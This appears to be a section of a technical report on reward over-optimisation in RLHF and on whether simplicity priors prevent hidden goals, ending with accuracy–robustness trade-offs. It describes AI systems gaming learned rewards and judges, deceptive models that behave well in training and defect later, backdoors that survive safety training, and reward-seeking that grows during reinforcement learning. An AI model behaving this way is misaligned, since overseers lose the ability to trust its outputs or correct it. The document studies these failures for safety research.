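A second stage then trains the language model, called the policy, to write responses with high scores. The reward model's training pairs usually come from the policy before this stage. If that early policy hardly ever wrote some kind of response, mistakes about it barely affected the reward model's average loss. But if the reward model scores such responses far too highly, the second stage makes them more common. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime where raising the learned reward lowers the true reward.

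### What the KL penalty charges for a rare response

When a model is optimised against a learned reward, the standard regulariser is the KL penalty, β × KL(policy ‖ reference). This penalty also limited the spread of bad behaviour from fine-tuning on narrow tasks.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response with probability q = 0.000001, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. All other responses score about zero. If the policy raises the bad response's probability to α = 0.001 and scales all the others down evenly, the divergence is

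α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.006 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. The average reward rises by about 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. With β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.0006. It would take a β of about 170 to cancel the gain.

The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The bad response therefore takes more than half of the total probability once its reward exceeds about

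β log(1/q).

With β = 0.1, this threshold is 1.4 for a response with a probability of one in a million and 2.8 for one in a trillion, so the error has to be only twice as large for a response that is a million times rarer.

In practice, training can reinforce only the responses it samples. It will probably never sample a one-in-a-trillion response unless earlier changes to the policy have made that response more likely. This gives some protection that the formula leaves out.

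### Heavy and light tails

The gain in the example requires little divergence because the error is so large relative to its rarity. If the scores of the reference model's responses instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a policy at a divergence of K nats could gain at most √(2K) in average reward, which is about 0.11 at 0.006 nats. In the example, the same divergence gives a gain of 1, although the scores also have a standard deviation of about 1.

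*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a divergence from the reference model below ε. A reward X has a heavy tail if P(X > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every s > 0, e^(st) × P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases.

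To construct such a policy, give the responses that score above t a total probability of c/t. They add at least about c to the average reward, and the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises, while the gain stays at c or more. For example, if P(X > t) = 1/t³ and c = 1, the divergence is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. Such a policy nearly always behaves like the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and the true quality of responses has a light tail, the policy is hardly any better than the reference model, despite its very high reward.

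The penalty works if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true quality is also unbounded above, the best policy's average quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero. If error and true quality are both normal with equal variances, half of any gain in reward is a gain in true quality.

Whether the reward model's errors are independent of true quality matters, as well as how heavy their tails are. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad responses, but its errors on middling ones (within one standard deviation of the average) are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Although every error distribution has a light tail and averages zero, the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses, because an error large enough to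 produce such a score is more likely than quality high enough to do so.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Llama was so unlikely to write the best one that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it may have missed larger errors.

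One remedy is to cap the reward at a score that good responses also reach, so that the bad response in the example no longer has an advantage over them. But a cap can make the reward wrong. A stock-trading program with a capped reward, for instance, receives the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

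They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

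Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warned that this result may depend on their training settings. Even without the penalty, their training algorithm limited how far the policy could move at each step.

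A penalty that acts like early stopping helps only if it stops the policy near the peak in true quality, and the proxy score keeps rising past that peak. Light-tailed errors that were independent of true quality would not have produced such a peak. Kwa and colleagues think the errors and true quality were probably not independent.

### Low average error and high regret

A more accurate reward model seems the obvious solution. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked how accurate it has to be. They used two measures, for a true reward R, a learned reward R̂ and a distribution D of training data:

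- The reward model's error is the average of |R̂ − R| over D, divided by the range of R.
- A policy's regret is (best return − its return)/(best return − worst return), where return means total true reward. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

D is called safe, for a given ε and L, if *every* reward model with error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The policy is assumed to be optimal for the learned reward, with or without a penalty.

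If D gives every possible input some probability, D is safe for any small enough ε. With a penalty, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the policy will have less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy was not already optimal under the true reward and the penalty.

But "small enough" can be too small to achieve. Without a penalty, the derived ε is at most L × p/√2, where p is the probability of the rarest input. For p = 10⁻⁹ and L = 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reward range. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

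For a fixed ε, the result reverses. D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and visits only inputs whose total probability under D is below ε. This is because a reward model can give all those inputs the maximum reward while its average error stays below ε.

Fluri illustrates this with harmful chatbot answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The training data would contain almost none of these, so a reward model could score them highly with little increase in its average error. There are many such styles. If ε is 0.01 and more than 100 bad policies each use a different style, no training distribution is safe, because none can give every style at least 1% of the data.

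Penalties on drift do not remove the problem. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that, for any continuous penalty of fixed strength, the training distribution D is still unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the inputs that a worst-case policy visits. They proved a similar result for the KL penalty with reward models trained on preferences, which applies if, for every prompt, the reference model gives a low enough probability to at least one bad response.

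The earlier example shows why. A bad response takes over once its reward exceeds about β log(1/q), and an error of that size adds only

q × β log(1/q)

to the average error. With β = 0.1, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a one-in-a-million response and 2.8 × 10⁻¹² for a one-in-a-trillion response. As a response gets rarer, the error it needs grows slowly, while the effect of that error on the average shrinks almost in proportion to q.

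These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model makes D unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers that use ordinary spaces may well penalise those that use emojis too. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee based on average error alone, but they do not show that training on learned rewards usually fails.

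### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Christiano gave this as his general answer to Yudkowsky in 2018. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the total distance d into k rounds would add b × d × log k to the final gold score, if a and b stayed the same in every round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a larger gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original. With retraining of the reward model, the gold score stayed above zero even at large divergences. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked best. Gains became smaller after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained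 after the fourth.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

### Recent tests of penalties

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The gradient penalty favours policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. The idea is that mistaken rewards often form narrow peaks. The first two rows of the table give win rates against reference answers, and the others give accuracy on school maths problems:

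| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, learned reward, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, learned reward, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, language model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

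Without a penalty, training against the language-model judge reduced maths accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented this collapse. It also improved win rates in runs that all used early stopping, so its effect there went beyond that of stopping training sooner. When a rule checked the answers, there was less error to exploit, and the KL penalty did not help.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge that scores responses without first writing out its reasoning, and tried KL penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1. At every strength, the policy ended up exploiting the judge, and its score from a stronger gold judge fell. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty strength separately for each model, which may explain part of the difference,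 but the tasks and judges also differed.

The penalty can also block useful changes. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without the penalty made reward hacking less common. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty held the policy to the original model's mix of good and bad answers.

Some large training runs now omit the KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The paper argues for correcting the reward itself, since training with a KL penalty still maximises the same faulty reward, only over a smaller set of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in which situations a policy reaches instead of changes in its individual actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring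 those changes with KL leaves the heavy-tail problem in place.

### What to watch during training

Developers cannot detect a learned reward's errors from the reward alone, so they need a second measure of quality that is not used in training. They can use it to score fresh responses at regular intervals, plot the scores against KL, and keep the policy from before the scores start to fall. Gao and colleagues found that different optimisation methods reach the same improvement at very different KL values, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit another.

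People should also read some of the responses, because a policy can learn to fool the judges used to evaluate it. When Liu and colleagues switched to training against a judge that reasons before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose throughout training, but the policy had learned to write responses that fooled both judges. It also scored well on a public benchmark that uses a different judge.

In the worked example, the bad response has a reward of 1,000 and is a thousand times more likely than under the reference model, yet the average divergence is only 0.006 nats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how implementations estimate the penalty from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token. The sum of these differences over a response shows how much more likely it has become. Developers can sort responses by this total and by reward, then read those at the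 top of each list. By the 3/n rule, catching a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses takes about 3,000 samples.

Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose when a policy began to exploit its judge, so a sudden rise is a reason to inspect the outputs. A steady norm is weaker evidence that the policy is not exploiting the judge, because a mistaken reward can also form a broad, flat peak. Responses that keep getting longer, as Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments, are another warning sign.

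If these checks show over-optimisation, the results of Wolf and colleagues suggest adding the new responses to the preference data, retraining the reward model on all of it, and restarting policy training from the original model.

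## Whether a preference for simple models rules out hidden goals

Over-optimisation lowers the quality of ordinary responses, so developers can detect it if they have a second measure of quality. A hidden goal is harder to notice, because a model with one would do what its developers want throughout training and testing and would pursue something else only under rare conditions, for example once it concludes that it can no longer be corrected. This would be a malign failure in Christiano's sense.

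A model with a hidden goal seems to need extra machinery to check whether the conditions for acting on that goal are met, and to work out what to do when they are. A penalty on the number of parameters, the size of the weights or the running time should then favour an honest model, which simply does its task. Evan Hubinger examined this argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) and wrote that, if it was right, strong regularisation might be enough to prevent hidden goals.

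A preference for simple models doesn't rule out hidden goals if the honest model isn't the smaller one. Christiano asked in 2018 how much larger a model has to be if it must behave acceptably on *every* input as well as do its task. If it has to be much larger, a size penalty favours models that behave unacceptably on some inputs. That seems to be the case for small changes to images, where Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could learn the ordinary task but not the robust one.

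### Malign failures use trained parts

Christiano argues that a model has to use its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and that gradient descent can make a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that were active during training, under conditions that make them behave badly.

A discussion titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* turned this into the stronger conjecture that a model too far from its training data to be aligned will also be too far from it to act intelligently. One reply, apparently from Christiano himself, firmly rejected that version. The model's machinery does the same sort of work after deployment as before, but it may serve a different goal.

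Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall the well-known example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. If someone moves the coin, such an agent can run past it as skilfully as ever. It has no hidden plan and never checks whether training is over. "Run right" is arguably a simpler rule than "find the coin", so a preference for simple models could make this failure more likely.

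Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a model's abilities and its good behaviour may depend on different regularities in the data, so either could fail first as inputs become less familiar.

Another proposal is to shut the system down whenever its input looks unfamiliar. A second network learns to compress the training inputs, and a large compression error triggers the shutdown. A factory robot that opened the emergency exit would see daylight, which the network compresses badly, and stop. But a new machine with its own AI might look ordinary enough to compress well, even though the robot had never learned how to behave around it. A hidden goal could likewise depend on a fact that doesn't make the input look unusual.

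The exercised-parts argument is more useful for finding malign failures than for ruling them out. If the relevant machinery is active in training, researchers can study it there. Christiano added that regularisation can strengthen this effect, making possible malign failures easier to identify from behaviour on the training data. He did not think that regularisation's penalty on the extra machinery would by itself make bad behaviour unlikely. According to the reply in the later discussion, there is very little hope of detecting an arbitrary backdoor before anyone has seen its trigger, since its machinery may do nothing in training.

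### The last one per cent

In the 2018 exchange, one participant imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on behaving exactly as its overseers want. It spends the other 1%, which is well hidden, on working out whether it is still being tested and whether to defect. An agent that spent all its thinking on the task should earn a slightly higher reward, which raises the question of whether gradient descent would remove the hidden 1%.

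Freeing parameters for useful work may bring only a very small advantage. Suppose the loss is proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of useful parameters. Increasing N by 1% then lowers the loss by only about 0.1%. Gradient descent can follow a slope that gentle, but it only compares a model with its close neighbours, so to free that 1% it needs a path of small changes that mostly lower the loss.

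Whether training can remove a hidden goal depends on how the model works. If the model behaves well by default and has a switch for behaving badly, the switch stays off in training, so changing it would not reduce the loss. Over a long run, weight decay will remove the switch by shrinking its weights, but only where those weights have no other use.

The problem is worse if the model behaves well *because* it has worked out that doing so serves its goal for now. Weakening that reasoning would reduce the model's performance on its task, so gradient descent preserves it. A plain habit of doing the task would be simpler, but a partly formed habit may be no improvement, so gradient descent may not develop one. Alternatively, the habit might develop alongside the reasoning and gradually make it unnecessary. Argument alone is not enough to determine which would happen.

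Christiano responded by asking whether developers can get good enough at finding problematic inputs that these are much more likely to come up in adversarial training than after deployment. How good they need to be depends on how strongly training favours bad models. A modest penalty on the extra machinery could weaken that tendency, even if it never removes the last 1%.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. Such reasoning doesn't require a hidden goal, but it is the kind of extra computation that a preference for simplicity should remove.

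### Can the smallest circuit contain an agent?

Christiano posed a simpler version of this question in *Open question* (2018). A Boolean circuit is a fixed, loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a string of bits into an answer. He asked whether the circuit with the fewest gates that solves some problem to a given accuracy could be a "daemon", meaning an agent with its own goal that solves the problem only because doing so currently serves that goal.

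Paul Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a daemon, meaning a part with goals of its own. A daemon has to decide whether to predict well, and during training it always decides to. Replacing that decision with a fixed "yes" leaves only the computation that solves the problem. The resulting circuit is smaller, does equally well, and cannot later decide to predict badly.

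This intuition assumes that the deliberation and the useful work can be separated. They might share most of their gates, or be so tangled that nobody can tell them apart. Christiano considered the extreme case of a daemon scrambled with cryptography. The natural way to prove the conjecture is to show how to shrink any daemon, but no efficient procedure can shrink a scrambled one. A smaller circuit might still exist, but gradient descent is also an efficient procedure, so even a proof that the smallest circuit is safe would not show that training could find it.

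A counterexample is also easy to construct. If the task is to predict what a dishonest negotiator will do, the smallest circuit may well contain something that reasons like a dishonest negotiator. The task itself calls for an agent, so it would be unfair to blame the preference for small circuits. A later commenter therefore proposed asking whether the search for a minimal circuit can be responsible for the deception, or whether something else is always the cause.

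Christiano didn't think the answer mattered much in itself, because realistic training favours short descriptions over small circuits. A network can store one set of weights and apply it at a thousand places in an image, but a circuit needs a separate copy for each place. He hoped that working on this easier problem would produce ideas for harder ones.

### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger argued that the answer is probably yes, at least for some tasks. His argument goes like this:

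1. Take a large collection of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these labelled examples".
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score on the collection works by learning. For each task it searches for a model that fits the examples, then runs that model.
3. Assume that on at least one task the model it finds is deceptive.
4. Merge the collection into a single task that begins by picking one of the m original tasks at random. If Rᵢ is the score on task i, the score on the merged task is (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)/m. This is the same average as before, so the same circuit is still the smallest.
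5. The merged task is then a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The penalty in this argument applies to the outer circuit, so it favours a compact *search procedure*. The most compact search procedure does not necessarily find the most compact models. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

One commenter noticed that the last two steps apply to any property a circuit might have, not just deception, and don't assume that the circuit performs a search. They show only that a problem about a collection of tasks is equivalent to a problem about one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said that the story about search was there to make the assumptions plausible. The argument therefore depends on whether those assumptions are true.

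One objection to the assumption that the smallest circuit learns is that, if minimising the circuit removes every unnecessary computation, it should also replace the search with its stored result. Hubinger answers that storing a solution for every task eventually takes more gates than learning. If each stored solution takes 100 gates and a general learning algorithm takes 10 million, the learning algorithm is smaller once there are more than 100,000 tasks.

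A penalty on running time changes this comparison. Every stored solution adds gates to a circuit, but a program looks up only the one it needs, so the others add hardly any running time. Hubinger treated the fastest program as a minimal circuit, but discussion in the comments showed that the two can differ. He also gave another example, finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see how any table could beat a search. The critic agreed about that case but still expected the fastest solution to be a set of very good shortcuts. The critic thought people use learning when they don't know enough to write the solution down, so their use of it doesn't show that it is the fastest way to solve the problem.

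The other assumption, that the inner search finds something deceptive, is close to the original worry, applied to the inner search. Hubinger supported it by assuming that a fast search must favour simple models and that simple models can be deceptive. Anyone who doubts that simple models can be deceptive has no reason to accept his conclusion.

If a model learns internally, a penalty on the model does not automatically protect against what it learns. Large language models do learn new tasks from examples in their prompts, so internal learning is realistic, but this does not show that what they learn has goals of its own.

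The later commenter thought the guarantee might still extend to inner models. Suppose developers had a competitive and safe form of search. An outer model found this way would propose forecasts from an inner model, and an evaluator who understood the argument for safe search would trust those forecasts more if safe search had also produced the inner model. Training on the evaluator's judgements would therefore reward the outer model for searching safely. The commenter considered it totally unclear whether this could work, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not deter people from penalising computation.

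### Penalising computation that training never uses

A more direct approach, called a training trace prior, penalises only the parts of a model that do nothing during training. In an ordinary program, one could record which lines run on the training inputs and add a penalty for each line that never runs. A program containing "if this is deployment, do something else" would be penalised for the "do something else" instruction, because it never runs during training.

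One commenter suggested that weight decay already rules out hidden goals, since it shrinks any weights for which no gradient counteracts the decay. An L1 penalty would reduce those weights to exactly zero.

The reply was that a model can escape either kind of penalty if every weight contributes to something useful. The deployment check could even run in a different part of the network each time. One objection was that the machinery for choosing the location might itself be an easy target for weight decay, and that it was unclear why training would build it. The response was an example in which the model doesn't need to hide the check deliberately. Suppose a network learns to work like an interpreter, with a series of similar layers that each execute one line of a program stored in the network. If the program contains a loop, the input determines how many times it repeats, and therefore which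 layer runs the check. All the layers are used regularly, and none is dedicated to the check.

In the example, weight decay is less likely to remove the layers than the check. The network has to store the line containing the check and the instructions to follow if the check succeeds. Weight decay can remove these unless they share their weights with other stored instructions.

The same commenter was more worried about a circuit that helps with the task and is also deceptive, since a penalty on unused parts doesn't apply to it. He was still fairly optimistic, because good solutions in large networks tend to be connected by paths of low loss. This suggests that gradient descent can reach a solution that isn't deceptive, though it doesn't show that it will.

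A penalty on idle computation would also discourage useful emergency behaviour, a drawback its supporters say little about. A driving program may have a good response to a child running into the road but rarely use it in training, and the penalty would apply to that response just as it would to a plan to defect. As in the parcel problem, a penalty based on how often something happens cannot distinguish a rare mistake from a rare correct exception.

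### Simplicity and counting

The argument so far depends on the honest model being simpler. Hubinger summarises a case for the reverse. On a hard enough task, the simplest program that does well may be a short, powerful optimiser with a simple goal. Many such optimisers would do well in training because being selected serves their goals. Most possible goals, especially very simple ones, are not what the developers want, so the simplest successful program is unlikely to be aligned. Hubinger notes that this argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning.

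Another argument for expecting hidden goals is that far more hidden goals than intended ones would produce good behaviour in training. This count means little without knowing how strongly training favours each goal, because the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise. For example, suppose a network is trained to answer yes or no to strings of 20 bits, of which there are 1,048,576. After it has trained on 1,000 of these strings, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 functions still fit the data, and nearly all of them do no better than guessing on the remaining strings. Neural networks do generalise, so training can't be picking among the functions that fit at random.

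In a 2024 exchange, Hubinger replied that one should weight programs by length. If a computer reads random bits as its program, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose the intended goal takes 100 bits to specify, and each of about a million (2²⁰) hidden goals takes 110. Together the hidden goals get

2²⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰,

which is 1,024 times the weight of the intended one. With only 32 hidden goals of that length, the intended goal would be 32 times as likely as all of them together. The method avoids an elementary mistake, but the answer depends entirely on numbers that nobody has.

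Hubinger's critics objected that weighting by program length already assumes what kind of simplicity matters, and that neural networks don't work like random programs. One critic thought the formalism did harm by making weak intuitions seem more credible than they were. Hubinger accepted that it was not strong evidence for hidden goals, and said that it served to catch errors in reasoning. There is better evidence that networks tend to learn smooth, slowly varying functions before jagged ones. This differs from a preference for short programs, and it isn't clear what it implies about goals.

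He put more weight on *Sleeper Agents*, where deceptive reasoning survived safety training in the larger models. This is decent evidence that training doesn't always remove such reasoning, though critics are also right that the researchers had put it there directly.

Neither side's simplicity argument is strong enough to base plans on. A developer who relies on weight decay to prevent hidden goals assumes that the honest model has smaller weights than one with hidden goals, and no measurement supports that for a large language model.

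### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Newer work asks which behaviours become more common during training, and why. This avoids having to say which of two finished models is simpler. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 if a response shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait's frequency then changes by

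Cov(ω, s) = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s).

If 10% of responses show the trait, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.09 and that of all other responses by 0.99, the trait's frequency rises from 10% to 10.9%. This can happen even if the trait is not part of the reward, as long as it tends to occur in responses that score well.

In one test, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The equation tracked this change closely. Copying a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options and is much simpler than doing the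 sum, so a preference for simple solutions would hardly have helped.

The equation also shows why a well-hidden goal is hard to train away. If no sampled response shows the trait, its covariance in the sample is zero, so selection neither spreads nor removes it. Updates made for other reasons may still change it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, December 2026) presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can change the ones that favour misaligned traits. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model infers what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the task.

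A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose training includes 1,000 useful updates, and each one multiplies the odds of the strategy it reinforces by e^0.02. A general strategy starts out a million times rarer than a habit that works in only one environment. With a single environment, all 1,000 updates reinforce both, so the general strategy stays a million times rarer. With ten environments, each local habit gets 100 updates and grows by a factor of about 7. The general strategy still gets all 1,000 and grows by a factor of nearly 500 million, which makes it about 66 times as common as each local habit.

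This assumes that an update in one environment counts fully in the others. If it counted for only a tenth as much, the general strategy would still be about 165,000 times rarer than the habit. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model with the same prediction, similarly argued that reward-seeking wins if its advantage in transferring between environments outweighs how easily the local skills are learned. In that model, reward-seeking needs more varied training to take over when it starts out rarer, but enough variety is always sufficient.

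Training in many environments is the usual remedy for failures on rare inputs. It should discourage narrow mistakes like running to the right, but this prediction implies that it may also encourage a broader mistake, in which the model behaves well only where it expects a grader to approve.

Some evidence suggests that real training moves in this direction. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. Apollo Research reports that training gpt-oss-120b to exploit its reward raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33% to 86%. These experiments show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but they don't isolate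 the effect of variety.

Developers can try to change what training selects. The commenter on *Physics of RL* suggested rewarding responses for staying on the task, since a reward that depends only on the result leaves room for gaming the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes reward-seeking as one of several simple motives that can earn the highest reward. It also says that it is far from certain any of them will arise, for example because inoculation prompting may let the intended motives score nearly as well. Developers can check which motive a model has learned by using the test with conflicting beliefs about the grader, where the two motives lead to different answers on inputs they can run.

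## What fewer rare failures cost in accuracy, compute and usefulness

Compared with standard training, most measures that prevent more of the rare failures also lower accuracy, require more compute or make the model less useful. A developer who accepts large losses of this kind for a safer model may fall behind one who doesn't, and the less careful developer's models would then do most of the world's work. Paul Christiano has said that competitive pressure is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem.

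In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano asks for methods that are secure, competitive and scalable, and he thinks most research programmes are very unlikely to produce such a method. A method is competitive if a system built with it is about as capable, and costs about as much, as one built without it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits competitiveness into training competitiveness, which is roughly whether developers can afford to build the system, and performance competitiveness, which is roughly whether it works well enough for people to choose it.

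Caution alone can make a system less competitive. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. A developer who rejects every such design is safer, but gives up whatever those designs could have achieved. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a weaker standard, which allows developers to give up some benefits and doesn't require them to keep up with extremely incautious rivals.

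Yudkowsky's 2018 prediction about squiggles includes the word "competitive", so it would still stand if someone removed every squiggle but made the model far more expensive or much less able. Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano's plans would work even with ten times the computing power of a reckless project. Christiano wanted the work of keeping AI safe to stay small compared with the work of making it more capable. He compared this to writing a cryptography library, which is hard to get working but can then run at higher security settings with little further effort. He put the chance that alignment is like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it isn't.

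Relying on standard training requires almost nothing extra, because developers already use weight decay and similar methods to improve average performance. Stronger measures can reduce accuracy or usefulness, or require more parameters or compute.

### Lost accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where no training method can avoid this loss of accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1.

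The weak features, like the faint coordinates in the linear model, together predict the label very well but are easy to reverse. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 can give it the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, and the strong feature is misleading in 5% of them. The classifier can get at most a fifth of those misleading inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Now suppose an attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks just like an input from the other class with a misleading strong feature, so at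 least four fifths of the time the classifier follows the weak features and chooses the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, while one that is nearly 100% accurate without an attack has almost zero accuracy under attack. More data doesn't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many.

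Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images differ from this task, where noise makes the classes overlap. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change a pixel value by at most 0.031. After the researchers set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest gap in three other datasets was also at least three times the size of the usual attack.

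If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and safe against every change of up to r. It picks the class whose nearest possible image is closest to the input. An image changed by up to r is still within r of its own class and at least r from all the others.

This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training can find it, since nobody has a list of all possible pictures of cats. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which produce networks that do much better on the training images than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, but only 83.5% of the test images. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly.

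Dropout reduced this gap. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises answers that change under attack, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding it to plain adversarial training improved only ordinary accuracy. A standard regulariser that gives little protection by itself can therefore reduce the accuracy lost by using a stronger method.

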